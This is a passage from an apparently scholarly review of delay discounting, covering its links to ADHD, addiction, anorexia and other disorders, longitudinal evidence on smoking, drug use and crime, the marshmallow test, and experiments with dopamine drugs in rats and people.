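For internet gaming disorder, Weinsztok and colleagues found a d of .89 across 13 comparisons with 641 people. One study, by Raiha and co-workers, raised this figure, and the paper gives three different values for the average without it: .53 in the abstract, .59 in the results and .68 in the discussion. The most likely is .68, because it is also the lowest average in the paper's table of results with one study left out at a time. In the same table, .53 is the lower end of the confidence interval for all 13 comparisons. Another meta-analysis, by Yao and co-workers, found a d of .58. So people with internet gaming disorder probably discount more steeply than controls, by about as much as people with other addictions. For heavy use of the internet or a smartphone in general, the d was .16, which is not distinguishable from zero.

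### ADHD

The results for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder are smaller and more uniform. Jackson and MacKillop (2016), in *Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder and Monetary Delay Discounting*, pooled 25 comparisons with 3,913 people and found a d of .43. Results were consistent across studies, with little sign of publication bias. The effect did not depend significantly on whether the rewards were real or hypothetical, or on how common conduct disorder and oppositional defiant disorder were in the sample. Age also made little difference. *Do ADHD Symptoms, Executive Function, and Study Strategies Predict Temporal Reward Discounting* reports figures from this meta-analysis of .47 for participants under 18 and .40 for adults, although nearly all the adults came from clinics.

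At a d of .43, a random person with ADHD discounts more steeply than a random control about 62 per cent of the time, and small studies will often miss the difference. *Working memory and decision making in children with ADHD* cites a review in which only three of five studies found steeper discounting, and calls the evidence contrasting. The five studies included 231 children with ADHD, an average of about 46 per study. With as many controls, a study of that size would detect a true d of .43 a little over half the time, so about three of the five should be expected to find it. The study in the review that found no significant difference had a d of .33, close to the pooled .43.

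Marx, Hacker and colleagues (2021), in *ADHD and the Choice of Small Immediate Over Larger Delayed Rewards*, examined two kinds of task, using 37 comparisons of people with ADHD and controls, with 3,763 people in total. Fifteen comparisons used discounting tasks, which vary the sums and delays to trace a curve. The other 22 used simple choice tasks, which repeat a choice between the same two options, for example one point after 2 seconds or two points after 30. Schulze, Coghill and colleagues (2021) report in *Disentangling ADHD's Presentation-Related Decision-Making* that the groups differed by .43 of a standard deviation on the discounting tasks, the same as in the earlier meta-analysis. On the simple choice tasks the odds ratio was 1.9, so if controls took the small reward 40 per cent of the time, people with ADHD took it 56 per cent of the time. By a standard conversion, that odds ratio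 is equivalent to a difference of about .35 of a standard deviation.

Marx and colleagues found that real rewards nearly doubled the odds ratio on simple choice tasks, whereas Jackson and MacKillop had found no such effect on discounting tasks. The results may differ because participants in a simple choice task normally sit through the delay.

### Steep discounting or dislike of waiting

A child who takes one point after 2 seconds instead of two points after 30 may place little value on later rewards, dislike waiting, or both. Psychologists call the dislike of waiting itself delay aversion. According to *Psychometric properties of the Chinese version of the Quick Delay Questionnaire (C-QDQ)*, the psychologist Edmund Sonuga-Barke proposed that both motives drive the choices of people with ADHD. In his account, delay aversion is an acquired negative emotional reaction to having to wait.

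The hyperbola has no term for this reaction. One could be added by subtracting a cost for time spent waiting:

V = A / (1 + kD) − cT

T is the time the person must sit through, and c is how unpleasant each unit of that time is. In a questionnaire about $80 in 30 days, T is zero because the participant spends the 30 days doing other things. In a laboratory task with a 30-second delay, T is 30 seconds. A person with an ordinary k and a high c will look patient on the questionnaire and impatient in the laboratory.

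Discounting alone can't plausibly explain the laboratory choices. Under the plain hyperbola, a child who prefers the single point must have a k above 1/26 per second, which means a reward loses half its value in less than 26 seconds. With that k, $80 in 30 days would be worth less than a tenth of a cent today. Nobody answers money questionnaires like that consistently, so choices in a task with half-minute delays must depend heavily on something else, such as boredom, restlessness or the wish to finish sooner.

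The experimenter can separate the two motives by adding a pause after the small reward, so that each round takes the same time whichever option the child picks. A child who discounts steeply still prefers the small, early reward, but one who only dislikes waiting no longer gains anything by taking it and should switch to the larger reward.

In one study, 23 children with ADHD and 23 controls, aged 7 to 12, did both kinds of task. The children with ADHD discounted more steeply than controls when they had to live through the delays, but not when they imagined them. This fits delay aversion, but a study with groups of 23 would detect a true d of .43 only about three times in ten, so the result is weak evidence that the groups don't differ on imagined delays. The pooled d of .43 on discounting tasks, many of them hypothetical, suggests that they do.

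Other evidence for delay aversion doesn't depend on choices between rewards. The paper on the Chinese questionnaire reports that people with ADHD are unusually alert to signs of an approaching delay, much as anxious children are to threats. According to Schulze and colleagues, the theory predicts that when people can't escape a wait, their attention drifts to their surroundings and they become more active and less attentive. If that is right, some of the behaviour that leads to the diagnosis is a way of coping with delay. It also means patience in daily life depends on at least two quantities, only one of which a money questionnaire can measure.

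The two may not be equally important in everyone with ADHD. Schulze and colleagues pooled studies of decision-making for each of the three forms of ADHD. The correlation between diagnosis and poor decisions was .34 in people with both inattention and hyperactivity, but only .09 in those who were mainly inattentive and .10 in those who were mainly hyperactive. They suggest that the combined form may involve more delay aversion. But only three of the eight studies used discounting tasks, and the others used gambling or memory games, so this explanation is still a guess.

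### Other psychiatric diagnoses

Steep discounting also occurs outside addiction and ADHD. King and Ehrlich (2019) summarize, in a critical letter, a meta-analysis of 57 effect sizes from 43 studies of eight other diagnoses. Amlung, Marsden and McCabe (2019) defend the meta-analysis in their reply, *The Elusive Nature of Delay Discounting as a Transdiagnostic Process*. The table gives effect sizes as Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples. The last column converts g into the chance that a random patient discounts more steeply than a random control.

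| Diagnosis | Comparisons | Hedges' g | Chance that the patient discounts more steeply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bipolar disorder | 4 | .68 | 68% |
| Borderline personality disorder | 8 | .60 | 66% |
| Schizophrenia | 12 | .46 | 63% |
| Bulimia nervosa | 4 | .41 | 61% |
| Major depression | 7 | .37 | 60% |
| Binge-eating disorder | 7 | .34 | 60% |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 5 | .30 | 58% |
| Anorexia nervosa | 10 | −.30 | 42% |

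The figure for obsessive-compulsive disorder depends on one study. If that study is removed, the figure falls to .20 and is no longer statistically significant. The results for schizophrenia varied widely between studies. There were only four comparisons for bipolar disorder, and three lacked information on whether patients were manic or depressed at the time, which could strongly affect a choice about money.

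People with anorexia nervosa, who severely restrict what they eat and persistently try to lose weight, are the only group in the table who discount less steeply than controls. This makes the pattern more informative, because general illness or distress would probably push every group in the same direction.

### Anorexia and body weight

The studies behind the anorexia figure have conflicting results. In *Increased capacity to delay reward in anorexia nervosa* (2012), Steinglass, Figner and colleagues gave 36 underweight patients and 28 controls choices about money. The patients discounted less, by a little over half a standard deviation. In *Temporal delay discounting in acutely ill and weight-recovered patients with anorexia nervosa* (2015), Ritschel and colleagues tested 34 ill patients, 33 recovered patients and 54 controls, and found no difference in k.

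*Computational Perspectives on Cognition in Anorexia Nervosa* (Radzikowska, Pike and Hall-McMaster, 2025) describes a study by Decker, Figner and Steinglass (2015) that followed patients with anorexia through treatment. At the start, 59 patients discounted less steeply than 39 controls, mainly because of the patients who restricted their food without bingeing or purging. After regaining weight, 43 of the patients took the test again, along with 31 controls, and the groups no longer differed. Brain scans did not support the idea that the patients had unusually strong self-control, since their choices were not accompanied by extra activity in prefrontal areas.

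If shallow discounting disappears with weight gain, it may be an effect of starvation rather than a lasting trait that helps cause the illness. Consistent with this, the questionnaire study *Increased self‐reported delay of gratification* found higher scores in acutely underweight women than in controls, but not in women who had recovered long before. Neither result is conclusive. Treatment changes more than weight, some patients did not return for the second test, and a difference can stop being significant in a smaller sample even if nobody's k has changed.

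Age may account for some of the disagreement. In Radzikowska and colleagues' summary, patients averaged 25 to 28 years old in the three studies that found shallower discounting, but 15 and 16 in the two that found no difference in ill patients. Age could matter because older patients have often been ill for longer and because healthy teenagers' choices are still changing. But the studies used different tasks, so age is only one possible explanation.

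The link may extend beyond diagnosed patients. Schuman, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Willing to wait*, found that symptoms of anorexia go with shallower discounting and more thought about the future. That fits a disorder in which people give up food now for a distant goal. But in *Reduced contextual influence on decision conflict during delay discounting persists after weight-restoration*, underweight patients made much the same choices as controls. They differed in how they moved the mouse cursor towards an answer, which suggested a steadier level of conflict between the options.

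### What else differs between the groups

Differences in income could also explain why patients discount more steeply than controls. *Delay discounting and family history of psychopathology in children ages 9–11* notes that choices between sums of money also reflect financial need and may reflect lower intelligence. The correlation of .27 between income and patience in Americans over 35 gives a rough idea of how much income could matter. If patients' incomes were one standard deviation below the controls', that correlation would produce a d of about .28 in discounting even if the disorder had no effect. This is nearly half of the .61 for addiction and about two-thirds of the .43 for ADHD. Income is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but a study that ignores it can easily report a difference twice the true size.

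Researchers can match the groups on income or education, or adjust for them statistically. Both methods can remove too much of the difference between the groups, like the genetic adjustment for education described earlier. Addiction causes people to lose jobs and savings, and if steep discounting leads to addiction and then to poverty, controlling for poverty hides part of the relationship between discounting and addiction.

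Intelligence raises the same problem in ADHD. *Neural dysfunction during temporal discounting in paediatric Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder and Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* compared boys with either disorder and healthy boys. Those with ADHD had a higher k than the healthy boys, but after adjustment for IQ the difference among the three groups was no longer significant (p = .06). The groups still differed in how they valued money due in one month. The genetic correlation between ADHD and discounting, described earlier, also disappeared once researchers controlled for the genetics of cognition. But the inattention in ADHD may itself lower IQ scores, so adjusting for IQ may overcorrect here too.

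Many patients have more than one disorder. Suppose that 60 per cent of people with schizophrenia in a study smoke, compared with 20 per cent of controls, and that smokers discount more steeply by .57 of a standard deviation, as in the first table. Smoking would then add about .23 to the difference between the groups, half of the .46 found for schizophrenia. The meta-analysis of psychiatric disorders could not correct for this, because studies reported drug and tobacco use too inconsistently. The problem is worse when studies recruit patients from clinics, because people with two disorders are more likely to seek treatment than people with one.

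Family studies reduce the worry that drugs themselves cause all of the difference. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the impact of environmental disadvantage* pooled four studies of young people with and without a family history of substance problems. Those with a family history discounted more steeply (d = .32, confidence interval .18 to .46). Their parents' drugs can't have directly affected their choices, except through exposure before birth. But some may have started using drugs themselves, and they share their parents' genes and often their financial troubles. Only studies that follow people from before the disorder begins can establish whether it or steep discounting came first.

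### Is such a general marker useful?

Bickel and colleagues call steep discounting a trans-disease process, one that occurs in many disorders and may contribute to all of them. If they are right, a treatment that makes people more patient could help with several conditions. Amlung and colleagues place disorders along a continuum, with most at the steep end and anorexia at the shallow end. The idea appeals to researchers who want to classify mental illness by underlying processes instead of lists of symptoms, as the US National Institute of Mental Health proposes in its Research Domain Criteria.

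The objection is that a test can't tell disorders apart if nearly all of them raise its scores. Bipolar disorder and borderline personality disorder, which doctors sometimes confuse, differ by only .08 in the table. The test is also poor at separating people with a disorder from people without one. If d is .61 for addiction and a doctor flags everyone whose ln k is above the midpoint between the two group averages, the test would catch 62 per cent of people with an addiction and also flag 38 per cent of everyone else. If 10 per cent of the population has an addiction, only about 15 per cent of those flagged would have one.

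The differences are smaller still outside clinics. *Evaluation of delay discounting as a transdiagnostic research domain criteria indicator* used questionnaires to screen 1,388 adults from the general community. Those above the cut-off for tobacco, cannabis or other drug problems, depression, post-traumatic stress, anxiety or ADHD discounted more steeply, but each condition accounted for only 0.3 to 1.4 per cent of the variance in discounting. The top of that range corresponds to a d of .24 if half the sample is above the cut-off, or .30 if a fifth is. People who screened positive for alcohol misuse did not differ from the rest.

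The results for anxiety are also hard to fit into a single continuum. In one of the anorexia studies that Radzikowska and colleagues review, more anxious people discounted less steeply, among both patients and controls. In the community sample, however, people who screened positive for anxiety discounted slightly more steeply. Anxiety could plausibly make discounting steeper by making an uncertain future payment less attractive, and shallower by making people reluctant to spend.

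Discounting is a weak and unspecific marker, but it could still help track whether a treatment is working. Doctors use temperature this way, although fever has hundreds of causes. However, a patient's k is often several times higher or lower on a second test, so a change due to treatment would be hard to distinguish from ordinary drift. Averaging over groups of patients avoids that problem, so the measure is better suited to judging a treatment in a trial than to diagnosing one person.

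## Studies that follow people over years

At least three processes could explain why people with addictions discount more steeply than controls. Steep discounting could lead people to use drugs, because the pleasure comes within minutes and most of the harm years later. Drug use could make discounting steeper, by changing the brain or leaving people short of money. Or something else, such as poverty, weak reasoning or certain genes, could cause both. Researchers who test everyone only once would see the same gap between the two groups in each case.

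Follow-up studies measure discounting before most participants have used a drug, then return to the same people later. If the steep discounters are more likely to start using, drug use can't have caused their earlier scores. If discounting steepens after people start, the drug may have caused the change. A common cause is harder to exclude, since poverty could raise a child's discount rate at 14 and also lead to smoking at 17.

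### Smoking between 14 and 22

IMAGEN is a long-running study of young people at eight sites in France, Ireland, England and Germany. *Trajectories of delay discounting and smoking from adolescence to young adulthood* (Dali, Poulton and colleagues, 2025) used its data on 1,668 participants who had attended at least two of four rounds, at ages 14, 16, 18 and 22. At each round, the participants took the MCQ and reported how much they smoked. Between 14 and 22, the share who had never smoked fell from 75 to 24 per cent, and the share who smoked daily rose from 2 to 20 per cent.

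The researchers fitted two models. One places each person in one of four states at each age: never smoked, smokes occasionally, smokes daily, or has smoked but not in the past 30 days ("non-current"). In this model, people can change state at any moment between rounds, but they can't go from never smoking to daily smoking without first smoking occasionally. The model estimates a hazard for each move, the rate at which people in one state move to another. A hazard ratio of 1.07 means that this rate is 7 per cent higher for each one-unit rise in ln k, which is equivalent to multiplying k by about 2.7.

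| Move | Hazard ratio per unit of ln k | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Never smoked to occasional | 1.07 | 1.02 to 1.12 |
| Occasional to daily | 1.09 | 0.99 to 1.21 |
| Daily to occasional | 1.02 | 0.87 to 1.19 |
| Occasional to non-current | 1.49 | 0.96 to 2.32 |
| Non-current to occasional | 1.59 | 1.03 to 2.46 |

Dali and colleagues conclude that steep discounting predicts who starts smoking but not who goes on to smoke daily. Their figures don't support such a sharp distinction. The estimate for moving to daily smoking is slightly larger than the one for starting, but less precise, so the two effects could easily be the same size.

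The ratio of 1.59 is probably misleading as evidence that steep discounters relapse. The model estimates that a spell of occasional smoking lasts about a month on average, but the researchers saw participants two or more years apart, so the data provide little information about how fast people move in and out of this state. Steep discounters also seem to stop sooner, with a ratio of 1.49. Together, the two ratios imply that the number of occasional smokers per non-current smoker rises by only about 7 per cent per unit of ln k. Dali and colleagues think these moves mostly reflect fluctuations in teenage smoking rather than attempts to quit.

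The other model estimates a starting level and a rate of change for each person's discounting and for the number of days they smoked in the past month. It then tests whether the level and rate of change of one predict the rate of change of the other. People who discounted more steeply at 14 increased their smoking more. So did people whose discounting became steeper over the years, although this can't show which change came first, because both were measured over the same period. Neither the initial level of smoking nor its growth predicted a change in discounting.

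Average discounting did not change significantly either. The mean ln k was −4.66 at 14 and −4.88 at 22, which correspond to half-value delays of 106 and 132 days. Dali and colleagues take this stability as a sign that steep discounting is an early risk factor for smoking and not a result of it, but an average is a poor test of that. Suppose taking up daily smoking raised a person's ln k by 0.57 standard deviations, the whole difference between dependent smokers and controls in the 2011 meta-analysis. The share of daily smokers rose by about 18 percentage points, so the average ln k would have risen by only 0.15, and a small decline in discounting with age could have cancelled that out. The individual slopes are a better test, but the confidence intervals for smoking's effect on them extend far on both sides of zero. IMAGEN therefore gives good evidence that steep discounting precedes some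 smoking, and weaker evidence that smoking leaves discounting unchanged.

### How much a hazard ratio of 1.07 matters

The standard deviation of ln k at age 14 was 1.49, so a hazard ratio of 1.07 per unit of ln k is about 1.11 per standard deviation. In the model, 68 per cent of people who have never smoked start within eight years. Someone whose ln k is one standard deviation above the average would have a half-value delay of 24 days and about a 72 per cent chance of starting in that time. Someone one standard deviation below would have a half-value delay of about 470 days and about a 64 per cent chance. An almost twentyfold difference in k therefore changes the chance of starting to smoke by about eight percentage points.

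Earlier studies found effects of similar size. One followed 947 adolescents from age 15 to 21. The review *Time-discounting and tobacco smoking* reports that each standard deviation of steeper discounting raised their odds of taking up smoking by 11 per cent (confidence interval 3 to 23). Dali and colleagues add that smoking had no significant effect on discounting in that study, and that discounting did not distinguish teenagers who took up smoking quickly from those who did so slowly. The review also describes a Japanese panel of 10,638 people, in which those whose discounting was one standard deviation steeper were 4.5 percentage points more likely to become smokers.

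This agreement is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still reflect a common cause. Neither IMAGEN model included family income or intelligence, both of which are linked to discounting. Genes could also be a common cause, but the twin study by Anokhin and colleagues is evidence that they aren't the whole explanation. Among the twins they tested at 12 and 14, those who preferred the immediate reward were more likely to smoke at 14, and the review reports that this association was independent of genetic factors.

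### Other drugs

Dali and colleagues cite follow-up studies in which steep discounting also predicted later use of alcohol, cocaine or several drugs. Two other studies found no such link.

Isen, Sparks and Iacono (2014), in *Predictive validity of delay discounting behavior in adolescence*, gave 675 twins imaginary choices about money at 14 or 15. Those who discounted more steeply also tended to do so at 17 or 18, when the rewards were real. This supports the use of hypothetical tests, because after about three years the participants can't simply have repeated a recent answer. But the early scores did not predict a broad index of substance problems and uncontrolled behaviour in late adolescence. Boys who discounted steeply had used more drugs in the past, but differences in cognitive ability accounted for this link. In these boys, at least, a common cause explains the link better than an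 effect of patience on drug use.

In the largest study, discounting also did not predict which children started using substances within about three years. Gilman, Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Impulsivity-related predictors of adolescent substance use initiation*, analysed 11,527 children from the ABCD study, who were about ten at the start. They counted a child as having started after more than a sip of alcohol, more than a puff of nicotine or cannabis, or any use of another drug.

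The study also measured how well sets of information predicted which children started using drugs. Its measure was the AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen child who started than to one who didn't, so guessing gives 0.5. Family background and demographics alone gave 0.688. Adding discounting and two other behavioural tasks raised this only to 0.690, whereas adding questionnaires about impulsiveness and behaviour raised it to 0.712.

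These results are compatible with IMAGEN's, because only 3.3 per cent of the children had started using drugs, too few to detect a small effect reliably. The researchers split the sample in two and accepted a predictor only if it was significant in both halves, each of which contained about 190 children who had used something. If the true odds ratio were 1.11 per standard deviation, each half would have about a 30 per cent chance of detecting the effect, and the chance that both would detect it would be less than 10 per cent. Gilman and colleagues' own simulations likewise found a power of about 30 per cent to detect an effect of discounting in a sample of 5,000. Many of the children also gave inconsistent answers, which would make a small effect even harder to detect. The study rules out discounting at age ten as a useful screening test for early drug use, but discounting could still have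 a small influence on it.

### Offending

Crime often brings a quick gain and a delayed punishment, so steep discounters might commit more of it. *Value preference in forensic population* (Sebalo, Darashkevich and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies of people with criminal records. Only two followed people over time, and their results conflict.

The positive result comes from 411 men in the Cambridge Study in Delinquent Development, a British cohort. At 18 they said whether they would rather have £10 now or £20 in a year, and at 32 and 48 they chose between £50 now and £100 in a year. Someone indifferent between these options has a half-value delay of one year. The men who preferred the immediate money had more convictions, even after the researchers adjusted for other known risk factors. However, some of the convictions must have come before the answers at 32 and 48, so part of the association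 could reflect the effect of a criminal record on a man's finances and outlook.

The negative result comes from 215 Dutch parolees with substance use disorders, whose discount rates were unrelated to violent or property crime. These men all had a history of both crime and addiction, so their discount rates probably varied less than those of men in general. The sample was also so small that a study of its size would miss a correlation of .14, the average between discounting and addictive behaviour in an earlier meta-analysis, about half the time. The Dutch study therefore does little to contradict the British one.

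Sebalo and colleagues also describe two follow-ups that fell outside their review's criteria. In one, boys who chose a smaller immediate reward at 13 were more likely to have a conviction by 31, for violent as well as property crime, though the link weakened once the researchers considered the total number of crimes. This is better evidence about timing than the British study, because the single measurement came before most of the men's opportunities to offend. The other follow-up tested whether discounting predicted later crime and whether crime predicted later discounting. Steep discounting predicted property crime one year later but not two years later. Violent behaviour predicted steeper discounting a year later, but steep discounting did not predict later violence. The finding on violence is a rare sign that people's behaviour, or its consequences, can alter their discount rate.

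### Discounting during treatment

If drug use steepens discounting, people should become more patient after they stop. Ex-smokers do discount less steeply than current smokers in some comparisons, but this may be because patient smokers are more likely to quit. Dali and colleagues favour the second explanation, citing work in which people who discounted steeply at the start were more likely to return to smoking, while their discount rates stayed about the same.

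De Wilde, Bechara and colleagues (2013), in *Risky Decision-Making but Not Delay Discounting Improves during Inpatient Treatment*, tested 37 patients in a Belgian clinic who were dependent on alcohol and other drugs. The patients took a discounting test after two weeks of abstinence and again after four more weeks of treatment. For rewards of €10, €30 and €100, the average logarithm of k changed by at most 0.05, whereas the initial gaps between the patients and healthy controls ranged from 0.26 to 0.56. The same patients improved on a gambling task, so some of their decision-making did change.

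But 37 people are too few to show that discounting stays the same. Individual patients changed considerably, with correlations of only .41 to .50 between the two tests. For the €100 reward, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the average change runs from about −0.4 to 0.3, so treatment could have removed most of the 0.56 gap or widened it by half. Another 20 patients left before the second test, and the controls took the test only once. The study also covers only the first six weeks of recovery, and any financial benefits of staying sober may take much longer to appear.

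### The marshmallow test

The best-known claim that patience in childhood shapes later life comes from a different kind of test. In the late 1960s the psychologist Walter Mischel and his co-workers began offering children at a Stanford University preschool a small treat immediately or a larger one if they waited alone until the experimenter returned. The score is how long the child waits. Because the treat is often in view and the child can give up at any moment, the score depends on the child's dislike of waiting and ability to distract themselves as well as on discounting.

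The original claims about the marshmallow test rested on little data (Watts, Duncan and Quan, 2018, *Revisiting the Marshmallow Test*). Of 653 children, the researchers reached only 185 for a follow-up in adolescence. The striking correlations came from the few dozen who could see the treat and had received no advice on how to wait. In 35 of them, waiting time correlated at .57 with scores on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance test. With so few children, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from .29 to .76, so the true correlation could be much weaker.

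Watts and colleagues repeated the comparison in a larger American study, using a version that ended after seven minutes. They focused on 552 children whose mothers had no college degree, partly because 68 per cent of the other children waited the full time, so the test could not distinguish between them. Each extra minute that children waited at four and a half was associated with reading and mathematics achievement about a tenth of a standard deviation higher at 15. This association was about half as strong as the original ones, and it shrank by two-thirds when the researchers adjusted for family background, early cognitive ability and the home environment. Most of the test's predictive power depended on whether a child could wait for 20 seconds. Associations with behaviour problems at 15 were much smaller and rarely statistically significant.

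Someone planning to teach children to wait needs the adjusted figure, though it may be too low if self-control had already helped the children learn before age four. The unadjusted association is the relevant one for forecasting alone.

### Wealth, income and health

Benjamin, Laibson and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting mid-life capital formation with pre-school delay of gratification*, surveyed 113 of the children from Mischel's original studies at an average age of 46. They asked about 11 outcomes, including net worth, income, savings, expensive debt, education and choices between earlier and later money. Before looking at any correlations, they published their analysis plan, which included a correction for the different versions of the test the children had taken. The average correlation between waiting in preschool and the 11 outcomes was .02.

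A broader index predicted the outcomes better, with an average correlation of .19. It combined the preschool score with personality ratings by the participants' parents at about 17 and by the participants themselves at about 27 and 37. Leaving out the preschool score made no difference. One reason the index did better is that dozens of ratings over 20 years contain less random error than a test lasting a few minutes. The researchers also collected the last ratings only about ten years before they measured the outcomes. And the index includes items on general cognitive ability, so it doesn't measure self-control alone. Still, a correlation of .19 accounts for less than 4 per cent of the variation in a typical outcome. The sample was small, and the participants were well educated and wealthy, so patience might matter more among people whom one bad decision would harm more.

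A Brazilian study extends the negative results to health and to a much less privileged group. In *Is waiting for rewards good for you?* (2024), Bado, Salum and colleagues gave 1,917 children, aged ten on average, 15 choices between one point after 2 seconds and two points after 20 seconds, with points exchangeable for sweets. Six years later, these choices did not predict psychiatric disorders, school performance, alcohol use, pregnancy, criminal convictions or body mass index. Only 35 participants had a conviction, so the study provides little evidence about crime. It provides much stronger evidence about weight, because the estimates rule out a body mass index more than about half a point lower for each standard deviation of greater willingness to wait. However, like the marshmallow test, this task largely measures tolerance of waiting.

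Bado and colleagues cite a study in which older adults who discounted steeply had a modestly higher risk of dying. If that link holds generally, it would help explain why older groups look slightly more patient on average.

### What one person's score foretells

Measurement error explains little of why these predictions are so weak. If the MCQ's reliability were only .67, correcting for it would raise the hazard ratio for starting to smoke from 1.11 to about 1.13 per standard deviation. Even a perfectly accurate version of the questionnaire would therefore miss most of what determines whether a teenager smokes.

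By the IMAGEN estimates, two 14-year-olds who have never smoked, one with a half-value delay of 24 days and the other with one of about 470 days, will most likely either both have smoked by 22 or both not have. If only one has, it will be the less patient one about 58 per cent of the time. For outcomes decades away, such as wealth at 46 or a criminal record at 31, the evidence supports at most a weak tendency in large groups. A small effect can still matter across a population. If steep discounting causes smoking, making a population more patient by one standard deviation would prevent about 4 in every 100 teenagers from starting, though no one could identify them beforehand.

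## Experiments that change how steeply people discount

People who differ in discounting usually also differ in income, schooling, health and genes. Experiments isolate the effect of one factor by changing only that factor. Researchers randomly give people a drug or a placebo, or test the same people on both, so an average difference larger than chance would produce must come from the drug. This is the most direct evidence of how much patience changes when one setting of a brain changes.

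A drug does more than adjust a single number in a formula. It acts on many brain regions at once, and it can also change how alert people are or how carefully they answer, which affects an estimate of k. Experiments also measure change in different units. One common scale is the shift in ln k divided by the standard deviation of ln k between people. Halving k lowers ln k by 0.69. That is 0.34 standard deviations if people differ as much as in the foraging study described earlier (standard deviation 2.05), and 0.53 if the standard deviation is 1.3.

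### Dopamine drugs in rats

Nerve cells release dopamine, which acts on two families of receptors, D1-like and D2-like, before a transporter protein carries it back into the cell. Agonists activate the receptors directly, and blockers stop dopamine from activating them. Drugs that act on the transporter, such as methylphenidate and amphetamine, leave more dopamine outside the cell.

*Dopaminergic modulation of reward discounting in healthy rats* (Castrellon, Meade and colleagues, 2020) pooled 117 results from about 1,549 rats. Positive figures in the table mean steeper discounting with the drug than with a placebo.

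| Drug | Cohen's d | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| D1-like agonists | .14 | −.10 to .37 |
| D2-like agonists | .04 | −.25 to .34 |
| D1-like blockers | .53 | .30 to .77 |
| D2-like blockers | .51 | .32 to .70 |
| Transporter drugs | −.34 | −.65 to −.03 |

Rats thus became less patient when a drug blocked dopamine and more patient when a drug left more of it in place. The agonists don't fit this pattern, since they should also strengthen the dopamine signal. There were signs of publication bias for both kinds of blocker, and leaving out any one of nine of the studies changed the conclusion about transporter drugs. The transporter effect became larger (−.41) and more stable when Castrellon and colleagues excluded drugs that act mainly on noradrenaline, another chemical messenger.

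Only about two-fifths of the results in these averages came from choices about delay, and the rest came from choices about uncertain rewards or physical effort. The drugs' effects did not differ significantly between these kinds of choice, but they did differ between breeds of rat. Transporter drugs lowered discounting by .90 in Lister Hooded rats and .44 in Sprague-Dawley rats, and had no clear effect in Long-Evans rats (.13). Different laboratories use different breeds, so these differences may come from the laboratories rather than the rats' genes.

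### L-dopa in people

The brain converts L-dopa, also called levodopa, into dopamine. Three placebo-controlled experiments with healthy volunteers have led to three different conclusions about how L-dopa affects patience.

In the first experiment, reported in *Dopamine, Time, and Impulsivity in Humans*, Pine, Shiner and colleagues (2010) analysed data from 13 people who made 220 choices on each of three days, after taking 150 mg of L-dopa, 1.5 mg of the dopamine blocker haloperidol or a placebo. The sums ranged from £1 to £150 and the delays from a week to a year, and the researchers paid out one choice from each day. L-dopa made people less patient, raising average k from 0.0034 to 0.0064 and the median participant's k by about 80 per cent. On the group's average curve for placebo, £150 delayed by about 35 weeks was worth £100 now. On L-dopa, a delay of only 15 weeks reduced its value that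 much. Haloperidol had no significant effect.

*Baseline impulsivity may moderate L-DOPA effects on value-based decision-making* used the same dose in 87 people and found no overall effect on impulsive choice. In the lighter half of the sample, who received more of the drug per kilogram, the effect on discounting depended on how impulsive people were to begin with. This fits a popular idea that patience follows an upside-down U as dopamine increases, so that more dopamine makes people who have too little more patient and people who already have enough less patient.

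In *Dopamine and Temporal Discounting*, Smith, Theis and colleagues (2025) then tested 76 people in a preregistered trial and found that L-dopa lowered the discount rate slightly. Neuroscience News' *Dopamine Boost Makes People More Patient* puts the fall in impulsivity at about 20 per cent. If that figure refers to the discount rate, k, the delay that halves a reward's value would lengthen from, say, 100 days to 125. The trial also counts against the upside-down U, because the effect did not depend on working memory, blink rate or impulsivity, which researchers often use as stand-ins for a person's natural dopamine level. However, Smith suggests these may be poor stand-ins.

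Smith and colleagues suspect that some earlier results were false positives from small samples, but Pine and colleagues' result is hard to explain by chance. Eleven of their participants faced identical choices on both days, and all 11 took the sooner reward more often on L-dopa, which would happen in about one in a thousand experiments if the drug had no effect. The tasks also differed, because Smith and colleagues' participants could get money immediately, whereas Pine and colleagues' earliest payment was a week away. Smith and colleagues' larger sample deserves more weight, but nobody has yet shown why the two results point in opposite directions.

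### Dopamine blockers in people

Blocking dopamine made the rats less patient, and it should do the same in people if extra dopamine makes them more patient. In most human trials, though, blocking it either had no effect or made people more patient.

Erfanian Abdoust, Froböse and colleagues (2024) ran the largest trial of haloperidol's effect on discounting, reported in *Dopamine and acetylcholine have distinct roles in delay- and effort-based decision-making*. They gave 62 young adults 2 mg of the drug on one day and a placebo on another, and each time offered them hypothetical choices between €20 now and €20.20 to €260 after 1 to 60 days. In the fitted model, haloperidol lowered ln k by 0.63 (95 per cent interval 0.24 to 1.08), which nearly halves k and lengthens the typical half-value delay from 102 days to 191.

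Yet people chose the later reward on 72 per cent of trials both with and without the drug. This only weakly contradicts the change in k, because for someone who follows the hyperbola exactly and starts at the typical k, the change reverses the preference in only 4 of the 105 pairs of options. A slight increase in random answering could hide those reversals. But because there are so few, the estimate of a large change in k depends on a small number of informative choices and on the model being right.

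Results for amisulpride, another D2 blocker, also conflict. In *Dopamine D2/3- and μ-opioid receptor antagonists reduce cue-induced responding and reward impulsivity*, people who took amisulpride chose immediate rewards less often than people who took a placebo. The difference was roughly d = .58, with a margin of error from .13 to 1.0 and about 40 people in each group. *A process model account of the role of dopamine in intertemporal choice* found no significant difference in the logarithm of k between 400 mg of amisulpride and a placebo in 56 people who took each on a different day.

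Sarmiento, Ríos-Flórez and colleagues (2023), in *Pharmacological Modulation of Temporal Discounting*, reviewed 19 drug studies in healthy people and concluded that D2 blockers increase preference for later rewards. They also cite a 10 mg dose of metoclopramide, a third blocker, as having this effect. They describe the rat meta-analysis as consistent with their review, but the meta-analysis found that D2 blockers had the opposite effect.

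One proposed explanation is that a low dose of a blocker mainly affects receptors that reduce dopamine release. Blocking those would increase dopamine, and the human results would then agree with the rats'. *Balancing Risk and Reward*, a review of dopamine and economic decisions, interprets an earlier haloperidol experiment this way. Erfanian Abdoust and colleagues reject this explanation for their own trial for two reasons. Brain scans in other people show that 2 mg occupies most D2 receptors in the striatum. The trial's participants also became less alert, whereas drugs that raise dopamine make people more alert.

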